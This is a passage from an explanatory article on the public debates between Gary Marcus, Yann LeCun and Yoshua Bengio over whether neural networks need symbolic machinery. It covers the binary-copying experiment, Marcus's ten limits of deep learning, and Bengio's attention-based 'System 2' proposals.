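# Public debates over whether deep learning needs symbols, 2018 to 2025

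## What the two sides disagreed about

Between 2018 and 2025, a group of well-known AI researchers argued in public about what neural networks would need to reason reliably. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Some researchers expected networks to reason reliably once they were larger and trained on more data. Others thought networks would also need mechanisms for manipulating symbols, like those used in algebra and ordinary computer programs. The best known of these critics was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Much of the argument was between him and people who had spent their careers building neural networks, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

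The quarrel came out of psychology, where it had been going since the 1980s, and it kept much of psychology's vocabulary.

### Symbols, variables and weights

Most of what "symbols" means in this debate is familiar from school algebra. In y = x + 2, the letters x and y are variables, or placeholders. The number 3 is an instance, setting x to 3 binds the variable to that instance, and addition is an operation. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) treats these four ideas as the core of symbol manipulation: computing by explicit rules over variables. A symbol is just a code that stands for something, like the pattern of binary digits that stands for a letter in a text file. The dispute is about operations over variables, which are rules that apply to every value a variable can take, including values nobody has tried before. For example, a function written to add two whole numbers needs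 no training on sums, and it works on pairs of numbers that no one has ever added. Marcus contrasts this with a learned arithmetic system that could add up a row of ones correctly until the total reached seven, and then failed.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal of its own. During training, a program gives the network an input, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating these adjustments when a network has several layers. Deep learning trains networks with many layers in this way, without anyone writing down rules. The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects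 to every unit in the next.

### Copying a binary number

Marcus (1998) published an example that he was still using 25 years later. He works through it at length in *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), the third chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001. The task is to copy a binary number. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and the test is 1111. Nearly everyone who sees the four pairs answers 1111, but a multilayer perceptron trained on them generally outputs 1110.

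The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network with no middle layer, just four input units wired to four output units. After each example, the usual training rule changes each weight by

small constant × (desired output − actual output) × input.

The last input is 0 in every training example. The weights leading out of it are therefore always multiplied by 0 and have no effect on the output, so training leaves them at their small random starting values. The desired last output is also always 0, so training adjusts the weights leading into it from the other three inputs until together they contribute nothing. When the network is given 1111, its last output is therefore 1 times an untrained weight, which is close to 0, and the network outputs a 0 in that position. It gets the first three digits right because the training examples included 1s in those positions, which allowed training to adjust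 their weights.

Marcus explains that adding a middle layer does not help because the weights into each output unit change only according to that unit's error. Even if the middle layer encodes the input usefully, the last output unit still has to learn its own mapping from that layer, and its training target is always 0. He calls this training independence. As a result, what the network learns about copying the first three digits does not carry over to the last one.

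A rule over variables, such as f(x) = x, does not have this gap. Replacing x with 1111 gives 1111, whatever values the last digit has had before. A computer chip's copy instruction likewise copies every bit in parallel, and the circuit for the last bit works even if that bit has never held a 1.

Marcus tested whether the network had failed only because its training examples never had a 1 in the last place. He trained a network to either copy a binary number or invert it (turning 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s), depending on an extra input. The inversion examples covered all sixteen four-digit numbers, including those ending in 1, but the copying examples all ended in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111.

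Marcus's own chapter is more careful than the use people later made of it. He stresses that the network's answer is mathematically sound, since the probability of a final 1 in the training data is exactly zero. The answer is wrong only by the standard of what people do. He also doesn't say that networks cannot represent copying. If the weight from each input to its matching output is 1 and all the others are 0, the network has essentially the wiring of a copying circuit. A network that encodes the whole number as a quantity in a single input unit even learns to copy from a few examples and extends this to any number. His claim is about what networks learn through backpropagation, given a particular design and input encoding. Years later, in *Not on the Best Path*, he made the same point to Hoffmann without those conditions, saying that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning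 a function".

Whether a network generalizes depends heavily on its design and on how its input is encoded. After Marcus reused the example in a 2018 critique of deep learning, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, found four ways to make a simple network solve it. One was to encode the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1, which they admitted was a hack. A better one was convolution, a design common in image recognition that applies the same weights at every position in the input. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one on the numbers from 0 to 31, training on the even numbers and testing on the odd ones. The fully connected network got 12% of the odd numbers right, averaged over 100 runs, and the convolutional network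 got all of them. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows the effect of encoding on a related task, recognizing pairs of identical letters. A code with a separate unit for each letter blocks generalization to new letters, while a code that spreads each letter over several units allows some.

The example proves that a network needs some source for the information that the last position works like the others, but not that it needs symbols. A fully connected network trained on those examples has no such source. Convolution supplies the information through the wiring. Marcus could fairly answer that a filter that does the same thing at every position is itself a rule over variables, since in his chapter he counts any network that computes the copy function as implementing one. The two camps would then agree about the network and disagree about what to call it, which happened more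 than once in the following years.

Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on cases that differ systematically from the training data. Almost everyone in the debates accepted that networks were weak at it in 2018, but they disagreed about how to fix the weakness.

### The quarrel of the 1980s

In 1986 two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* revived neural networks as a theory of the mind, under the name connectionism. The opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, rejects the assumption that learning means formulating explicit rules. They argued that learning finds connection strengths that let a network of simple units act "as though it knew the rules". Two years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that anyone who understands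 "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learned English from a phrase book might understand only one. They called this property systematicity and explained it by compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole comes from its parts and how they are arranged. Someone who understands the parts and the arrangement can therefore understand both sentences. They inferred that thought has parts, as sentences do, and that a network could at most be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: if connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, but if they explain it by building a symbolic system out of units, they have no alternative to offer. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists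 had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

### Three positions under two labels

The debate involved at least three positions, but the press still divided it into the two camps of the 1980s. At the end of 2019, *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a feud between "symbolists" and "connectionists".

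Marcus wanted hybrid systems, usually called neurosymbolic, that join a trained neural network to explicit symbolic machinery. So did Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often wrote with him, and Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who had worked on combining logic and networks since the 2000s. They were not proposing a return to hand-written rules alone. Marcus granted that operations over variables contribute nothing to learning and that deep learning had raised the standard there, but he argued that networks lack a reliable way to represent and use abstract knowledge. He took a technical version of this argument from a 2009 book by Garcez, Lamb and Dov Gabbay: conventional networks handle something like propositional logic, which deals in fixed statements, but have no good way to express "every" and "some". Marcus also often borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who divides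 thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Marcus compared language models, which are networks trained to predict text, to System 1, and classical AI to System 2.

Another camp expected progress to come from scaling, or increasing a model's parameters, training data and computing power. The scaling hypothesis holds that doing this with broadly known neural methods is enough, or nearly enough, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Its best-known text from these years is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that human knowledge built into a system tends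 to get in the way. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples were closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. Measurements known as scaling laws soon gave the camp a more quantitative argument than Sutton's.

Bengio and LeCun were closer to Marcus than to the scaling camp on what was wrong with existing networks, but they agreed with the scaling camp that nobody should install rules and variables by hand. Bengio said much the same as Marcus about the weakness of networks beyond their training distribution, and Marcus quotes him on it with approval. But Bengio sought the remedy within deep learning, in networks that would learn causal relations from the way data shift, or learn to divide themselves into reusable modules. LeCun, then at Facebook, also expected to need new kinds of network, ones that learn to predict how the world behaves, and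 he too saw no reason to build in symbols. A two-person debate could not show these mixed positions very well, and it let each side treat a point against one rival as a point against both.

### Ability, mechanism and origin

People in the debates also confused three questions: what a system can do, what mechanism it uses, and whether that mechanism was built in or learned. All three came up in October 2019, when OpenAI announced a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm, Kociemba's, had worked out the solution, while the neural network controlled the fingers. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* reports that others replied that the robot could have learned that part too with more training. The announcement was about ability, and Marcus's point was about mechanism. The reply did not contradict him, because it was about where such a mechanism might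 come from.

The same confusion got worse as systems grew more complicated. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Many such models also use tools, meaning they call outside software during a task, such as a code interpreter or Lean, which checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. If a model answers a hard arithmetic question by writing a short program and running it, the system really can solve the problem, and part of the computation is an operation over variables. Whether that vindicates the scaling camp or the hybrid camp depends on which of the three questions one is asking.

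Marcus (2003) had treated whether a network manipulates symbols and where symbolic machinery comes from as separate questions. In his book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, he calls it an empirical matter whether any given network implements symbol manipulation: "some models will, some models will not." He leaves the origin of the machinery, in the child and in evolution, to a later chapter. He also splits symbol manipulation into three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the mind represents relations between variables, that it has representations nested inside one another (the book that is on the table), and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds (Felix from cats in general). Because the mechanism and its origin are separate questions, a network might acquire symbolic machinery by training alone, in which case Marcus would be right about the mechanism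 and the scaling camp right about how to get it.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that neural networks can learn to represent a token's role separately from the token itself. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow either an ABA or an ABB pattern. Marcus and his colleagues had used the same patterns in 1999 with seven-month-old infants, who listened to "sentences" such as "ga na ga" for two minutes and afterwards paid more attention when new syllables broke the pattern. Li and Webb altered the network's internal activity at one token, subtracting the average pattern for role A and adding the average pattern for role B. If the network represents the role separately from the token, its answer should flip to the one the other rule gives. The answer almost never flipped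 in networks trained on 200 examples, but always flipped in those trained on 100,000 or more. When each training token appeared in only one role, the flips almost disappeared even though the networks still scored near the maximum on ordinary test items, so high scores on familiar tests were little evidence of the mechanism.

Their result on the origin of symbolic processing counts more against Marcus's position. The same signs of it appeared in multilayer perceptrons, the design he had criticized. With a large enough vocabulary, these networks also handled tokens in roles those tokens had never filled in training, which is close to what he had asked networks to do with the last binary digit. They could do this because their training data was varied, whereas Mitchell and Bowers had needed special wiring. They required a lot of data, though, while Marcus's human subjects needed four examples.

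Large language models show related structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied seven of them and found that a formula that pairs each element with its position and adds up the pairs could closely approximate the models' internal representations. The formula uses tensor products, which co-author Paul Smolensky had proposed in 1990 as a way to encode symbol structures in networks. When the researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the lawyer, the model behaved as if it had read the altered sentence. This is good evidence that training alone can produce bindings between variables and instances. Marcus had discussed tensor products in his book, and his reservation still applies that they represent bindings but a system needs further machinery to operate on them.

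## The 2018 exchange over the limits of deep learning

On October 5, 2017, Marcus and LeCun debated at New York University under the title *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Innate machinery here means structure that designers put into a system before it learns anything. In announcing the event, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness compared the question to an old one in psychology. Nativists think the brain starts out with a good deal of machinery for particular domains, while empiricists think it relies mainly on general ways of learning.

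Marcus brought a list of ten things he thought an AI system should start with, and soon afterwards published it in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Some came from his own book, such as operations over variables and the distinction between a kind and its individual members. Others came from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on infants, such as representations of objects and places. The list also included causality and translational invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same thing when it moves. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was moderating, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate.

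Marcus writes cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights. Marcus thought LeCun wanted something close to this. But *a* cannot be zero, because every learner has to generalize in some way and, by the No Free Lunch theorem, no single way is best for every problem. LeCun's most famous work also counts against the extreme view, since a convolutional network has translational invariance built into its wiring. Marcus quotes LeCun's own claim, in a 1989 paper, that generalization improves as more knowledge is built in.

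Marcus's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that had taught itself to play Go better than any person. DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*. Marcus pointed out that its programmers had supplied the rules, the layout and symmetries of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. He admitted that this worked better as a criticism of DeepMind's description than as an argument for innate structure in general, since nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem. DeepMind's later program MuZero, announced in 2019, learned the rules for itself and played both Go and Atari games, but it kept the tree search.

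### Ten limits

Marcus made his wider case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), posted on January 2, where he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Others had also seen progress slowing. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, had said two weeks earlier that image and speech recognition had reached diminishing returns. According to *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) in the online magazine Synced, Geoffrey Hinton, the third of deep learning's best-known pioneers, had agreed with LeCun and Bengio at a conference the previous October that research was no longer advancing quickly.

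Three of Marcus's ten limits are about how networks learn and generalize. He called deep learning "data hungry" and illustrated this with an invented word. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Deep learning at the time had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. A language model in 2026 can use a new word after reading its definition in the prompt, although its training takes far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

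He also wrote that what networks learned was shallow and transferred poorly. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a DeepMind system that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in reading comprehension. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, such as one about a made-up quarterback in a made-up bowl game, the average accuracy of sixteen models on questions about the passages fell from 75% to 36%. Transfer has since improved a great deal, and by 2026 a single model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions without separate training for each.

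The limit closest to the quarrel of the 1980s was that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause. For this claim, Marcus relied on experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had trained networks to interpret commands in a small made-up language, such as "jump around left twice". *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018), a blog post from that March, reports that the best score fell from 99.9% to 20.8% when the test commands were longer than any in training. Networks trained with "jump" only on its own could almost never follow "turn right and jump". The blogger had run into the same problem with images. Networks that had learned to recognize rotated digits and digits in negative colors could not recognize a digit that was both. The structure that McCoy and colleagues found in large language models in 2026 suggests that this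 limit came from those networks and their training and does not apply to neural networks in general.

Three more limits concern knowledge and inference. Marcus wrote that a system unable to tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" could not work out who was leaving whom. He and Davis had collected questions that people answer without any training, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, or whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Ordinary chatbots answer them easily in 2026.

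He added that deep learning made little use of what people already know. One network had learned to predict whether towers of blocks would fall, but it had to learn the physics from pixels, without being given Newton's laws. There was also no straightforward way to give a network a general statement like "all men are mortal". People now give models such statements in plain English, in the training text or the prompt, though a model may still fail to apply a rule it has been given.

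The last limit in this group was that deep learning could not inherently tell causation from correlation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but growing taller does not teach anyone words. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* summarizes a more exact version of this argument by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award. Pearl distinguishes noticing that two things go together, predicting what will happen if one acts, and working out what would have happened if things had been different. Each level requires more than the one before, and correlations cannot show what an action will do without a causal model. Language models in 2026 can explain the link between height and vocabulary correctly. But their training data includes many explanations by people who understand causes, so a correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence that they have a causal model.

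The other four limits are about whether people can rely on these systems, and they have changed less.

- **Transparency.** A network's developers could identify its parts only by their position, such as a given unit in a given layer. In 2026 researchers can find and edit some of what a network represents, but they generally cannot read off why it gave a particular answer.
- **Stability.** Deep learning assumes that the world will go on resembling its training data. Marcus's cautionary example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and worked well until it missed the peak of the 2013 season. Most models in 2026 still stop learning when their training ends, and keep up with events by searching the web.
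- **Trust.** Researchers had made image networks mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. People still find inputs that make the best models go wrong.
- **Engineering.** Nobody could guarantee how a learned component would behave on new data, which made it risky to build into a larger system. Developers in 2026 still depend on testing, without the guarantees Marcus wanted.

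### What Marcus said about networks in principle

Nine of the ten headings, all but the one about a stable world, include "thus far". Marcus also accepted that, with unlimited data, a deep network could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, and he said there was nothing wrong with the mathematics. He traced many of the limits to the problem he had seen in his copying experiments, that networks do well near their training examples and badly beyond them. Here too he qualified the claim, writing that deep learning had no general solution "as yet".

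He was less careful elsewhere. He wrote that problems of common sense "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for" and that they also required entirely different tools. This is a claim about the method itself, and progress since then is strong evidence against that claim.

Marcus's comments on unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabeled data, are the easiest to check. LeCun favored a version in which a network predicts the next frame of a video. Marcus thought this was useful but saw no advance in it "towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next word. Marcus was wrong about open-ended inference, but interpretability and debuggability are still problems.

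### The replies

Within two days Thomas Dietterich, a senior figure in machine learning, had posted at least ten tweets in response. The Next Web, a technology news site, reproduced the first, in which he called the article disappointing and complained that it barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments, such as translation. His more interesting objection was that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then writes the translation. He noted that this worked better than anything classical AI had produced. Dietterich also described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out. Marcus had praised some of the same work because some of those parts carry out operations over variables, so the two agreed more on this than the tweets suggest.

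LeCun wrote that "Tom is exactly right". As Synced reported, he suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which relies on labeled examples, and said the paper had "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Marcus had not confused the two, since he discussed unsupervised learning at some length. But he defined deep learning by its main use at the time, classifying patterns, and mentioned text and image generators only in a footnote or not at all. LeCun was right that this target was too narrow, because the systems that later overcame several of the limits learned mostly from unlabeled text.

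Marcus recommended unsupervised learning, hybrid systems, ideas from psychology and harder tests, such as having a robot assemble shelves from the instructions. He said that nobody needed to give up deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a toolbox that also needs hammers and wrenches. The Next Web nonetheless reported that he wanted the field to abandon deep learning and start over. He was partly to blame, because he had tweeted the previous September that "Deep Learning is not enough, and we need to start over". He answered his critics in an online essay, *In Defense of Skepticism about Deep Learning*. In a later Noema article, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he recalled that LeCun had dismissed one of his 2018 essays defending symbols as "mostly wrong".

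### LeCun and Manning on structure

LeCun had a calmer discussion of similar questions on February 2, 2018, with Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who works on language and computing. Abigail See (2018), who moderated it, expected more disagreement than she got. Both men accepted that a network needs some structure. Manning called structure a "necessary good", because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. LeCun called it a "necessary evil", because any assumption designers build in will be wrong for some of the data. He thought a network without such assumptions would work just as well but take longer to train, and speculated that even convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

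Manning argued that networks for language should be recursive because language is, with phrases inside phrases. He conceded that networks built this way had only mixed success. LeCun's position on this point has held up better so far, since the leading language models of 2026 have no wiring for grammatical trees. But he was objecting specifically to hard-wired structure, and See notes that networks can also compute structure as they run. One example is attention, a mechanism that computes which parts of a network's input are relevant to one another. In the terms of the earlier debate, LeCun was disputing where structure comes from and did not object to networks having it.

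They also disagreed about unsupervised learning. Manning thought the right built-in structure would make it possible, while LeCun thought unsupervised learning would make such structure unnecessary. Near the end, LeCun said that language was "not that complicated" and not crucial to general intelligence, since orangutans are almost as intelligent as people and have no language. Manning replied that language is how one person's intelligence becomes a whole society's. LeCun's remark gave no reason to expect it, but much of AI's progress over the next few years came from training on text.

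### The quarrel at the end of the year

The next argument began with an interview that Bengio gave to *Technology Review*. Mila, his institute in Montreal, posted it on November 20 as *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* (2018), with a summary about the AI arms race and developing countries. Marcus noticed a different passage, in which Bengio said he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted the interview and pointed out that he himself had said much the same in 2012. LeCun took this badly, and Dietterich, Pearl and Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, soon joined the argument.

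In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), published in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus wrote that LeCun had falsely accused him of hating deep learning and had said he had no right to criticize it because he did not develop algorithms. LeCun's tweets were somewhat less sweeping. He told Marcus to stop making a career of criticism without practical alternatives, but then added that anyone may criticize without offering an alternative, though they cannot take credit for a solution they have not proposed.

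The exchange included substantive arguments as well as insults. Dietterich argued that nobody knew the limits of deep learning. Marcus agreed that nobody had proved any, but said there was strong evidence of some. Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues provided a new example when they showed that image networks failed on ordinary objects in unusual positions and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. LeCun compared the images to Picasso paintings. Marcus replied that some were real photographs, and that people should not expect networks to reason if they struggled with recognizing objects, which was supposed to be their strength. This inference from vision to reasoning predicted later developments poorly, since reasoning improved quickly even while networks kept making odd visual mistakes.

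Marcus had better support for his claim about hostility to symbols. In a 2015 talk called "Aetherial Symbols", Hinton likened reasoning with formal symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once thought light needed to travel. In a review for *Nature* the same year, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio looked forward to combining learned representations with complex reasoning, but they wanted operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. So they agreed with Marcus that reasoning was needed but rejected his way of getting it. Marcus preferred a hybrid system by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette at DeepMind. They had found that a standard network could not learn Fizz-Buzz, a counting game with special words for multiples of 3 and 5, because it did not pick up the general rule. Their system, which learned by adjusting weights but also had explicit variables, did much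 better.

In December 2018 Marcus accused deep learning's supporters of an "imperialist" attitude, according to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*. In February 2019 he told Synced, in *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), that his view of deep learning had not fundamentally changed since 2012. He called LeCun a "frenemy" and remembered a wonderful dinner after their debate in New York. He also worried that funding might dry up if driverless cars were still demonstrations with people inside them in 2025. By 2025, cars with nobody at the wheel were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, and investment in AI was higher than ever. The argument on Twitter continued through 2019 and led to Marcus's debate with Bengio in Montreal at the end of that year.

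## Bengio's proposal for "System 2 deep learning"

On December 11, 2019, twelve days before his debate with Marcus in Montreal, Bengio gave a keynote in Vancouver at NeurIPS, the largest annual machine learning conference. In his slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), he explained why he thought it would not be enough to "just get a bigger brain", meaning larger datasets, larger models and faster computers. Deep learning still needed too many examples and too many human labels, and it made stupid errors.

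Bengio used Kahneman's two systems to describe what deep learning still lacked. He put the deep learning of 2019 under System 1, along with whatever people do quickly, unconsciously and without language. He put planning and step-by-step reasoning under System 2 and labeled them "future DL". Marcus made a similar division but assigned slow thinking to classical AI.

Bengio most wanted deep learning to achieve systematic generalization, the ability to combine familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in training. For example, a person trapped in a car might think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen anyone do it. Bengio said deep learning was not very successful at this kind of generalization, and he cited the same experiments by Lake and Baroni that Marcus had used in 2018.

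He also said classical AI could not learn efficiently from large amounts of data, handled uncertainty badly, and used symbols with no grounding in perception. It lacked distributed representations, which spread each concept over many units so that similar concepts get similar codes. But he wanted to keep some of its strengths, including knowledge in small exchangeable pieces and the manipulation of "variables, instances, references & indirection". The latter is close to Marcus's definition of symbol manipulation. He and Marcus disagreed mainly about whether a network could have these strengths without conventional symbols.

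### Attention as a way to handle variables

Bengio's main tool was attention. He had introduced it to machine translation with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho in 2014, and by 2019 it was the core of the transformer, the network design behind the best language models.

In an ordinary network, each unit always takes its input from the same other units. Attention lets the connections depend on the content. Each available item has a key, which works like a name, and a value, which holds its content. Both are vectors, or lists of numbers. The part of the network that needs information produces another vector, the query, and then computes

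Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying a query by each key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. If there are three items and their weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is almost exactly the first item's value. The weights vary smoothly, so backpropagation can train the network where to attend.

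Bengio wanted the receiving part of the network to get the key along with the value, so that it had a record of what the value belonged to. Programmers call this indirection, where a program refers to something by name and what the name refers to can change.

This is relevant to Marcus's example of copying a binary number. When attention puts all its weight on one item, it copies that item's value, whatever it is. A network with attention therefore has a built-in way to compute f(x) = x, which a multilayer perceptron lacks, though it still has to learn when to use it. Marcus could argue, as he could about convolution, that Bengio had wired in an operation over variables. Bengio could reply that the names and values were vectors learned from data, and that nobody had written any rules for them.

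### The consciousness prior

A prior is an assumption that designers build into a learner before it receives any data. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio proposed one modeled on conscious thought. He used "consciousness" to mean what a person is attending to at a given moment and can report, and he set aside the question of what experience feels like. In the keynote he connected the idea to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene had developed. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, and a few selected items at a time pass through a bottleneck and become available to the rest of the brain.

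Bengio's design has a large unconscious state and a small conscious one. At time *t*, a network F combines the latest observation, s, with its own previous state:

h(t) = F(s(t), h(t−1)).

The result, h, is a very long vector that summarizes everything the system currently has to go on. Another network, C, then uses attention to pick out a few elements of it:

c(t) = C(h(t), c(t−1), z(t)).

The short vector c is the system's "thought", and z is random noise that lets the system try out different thoughts. Another network, the verifier, compares an earlier thought with the current state and scores how well they agree. If the thought was a prediction, the score measures whether it came true. Training on that score also adjusts F and should push it towards variables that allow useful predictions.

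Bengio gave the example of a pile of blocks. Nobody can predict exactly where each block will land, so nobody can predict a video of the collapse pixel by pixel. But whether the pile will fall off the table is a single yes-or-no variable that may be easy to predict.

By 2019 he was stating the underlying assumption as a sparse factor graph. A factor graph breaks a complicated probability distribution into a product of simpler pieces:

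P(V) ∝ f₁(V₁) × f₂(V₂) × f₃(V₃) × …

Here V is the full set of variables, each Vⱼ is a subset of them, and each factor fⱼ expresses how the variables in its subset constrain one another. The graph is sparse if the subsets are small. For example, the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves only a few variables but predicts one of them very well. Bengio rejected many researchers' assumption that good high-level variables would be statistically independent, because a ball and the hand holding it are distinct but not independent.

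Bengio described reasoning as combining small pieces of knowledge in sequence, and compared these pieces to the facts and rules of classical AI. He said he was not proposing a return to symbolic representations, because he wanted something richer that could handle uncertainty and things that do not come in discrete units.

The 2017 paper contains no experiments, and Bengio himself pointed out a serious gap in it. A system rewarded only for correct predictions will attend to whatever is trivially predictable. He did not know what to reward instead, though he expected that an agent could eventually use success at its own tasks as the reward.

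### Modules that compete for input

Bengio also wanted networks to divide themselves into reusable parts. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), with Bengio as one of the senior authors, describes a recurrent network of this kind. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. In the usual type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), every part of the state can influence every other part, so keeping six independent processes fully separate would require five-sixths of the connections to have a weight of exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues built the separation into their network, arguing that the world is mostly modular. Two balls in a room, for example, move independently except when they collide.

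Their network consists of several modules, each with its own state and weights. At every step, each module compares its query with the current input and with a blank item made of zeros. The modules compete for a fixed number of active places, such as three out of six, which go to those that put the least attention on the blank. The active modules update their states, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules then use attention again to read from the rest.

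One experiment tested whether a network could reproduce a short string of characters after a series of blanks. Every training sequence had 50 blanks, but the test used 200. The researchers measured cross-entropy, which is 0 when a network gives all its probability to the right characters and rises as it gives them less. Every design scored 0.00 with 50 blanks. With 200, the modular network still scored 0.00. The next-best design, which used attention between memory slots, scored 0.13, a transformer scored 0.54, and the better of two LSTMs scored 3.56. The modular network probably did best because its inactive modules keep their contents unchanged during the blanks, however many there are.

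This task tests something different from Marcus's, although both involve copying outside the training distribution. Marcus's network had to copy a digit whose value it had never taken in training, whereas here only the length of the delay was new. The result is good evidence that the modules protect a memory, but little evidence about operations over variables.

The advantage was also less stable on a harder task, recognizing handwritten digits from pixels read one at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained their networks on images 14 pixels wide and tested them on larger ones. On images 19 pixels wide, a network with four of its six modules active got 73.4% right, against 52.2% for the better LSTM and 51.6% for a transformer. With five modules active, the score fell to 43.1%, below both. In other tests, the modular network predicted the paths of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number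 of balls changed, and it raised scores on many Atari games, which Bengio showed in his keynote. Goyal and colleagues said they were not trying to beat highly tuned rivals.

### Learning which variable is the cause

The most original part of Bengio's program was a way of finding causes. Correlations alone do not reveal them, as Pearl had argued, so Bengio proposed getting the missing information from how the data change. He assumed that the world usually changes because something has altered one or two causes and left everything else alone.

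Bengio, Deleu and colleagues explain this with rain and umbrellas in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019). Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The weather then changes so that it rains on 60% of days, but people still open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones.

| Probability | Before | After |
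|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Umbrella, if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Umbrella, if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, if there is an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Rain, if there is no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A model can describe these days in two ways. It can store the probability of rain and the probability of an umbrella given the weather (the first three rows), or the probability of an umbrella and the probability of rain given whether there is an umbrella (the last three). Both descriptions are complete and fit the original data equally well. But after the weather changes, only one number needs correcting in the first description, which follows the causal direction, compared with three in the second, which reverses it.

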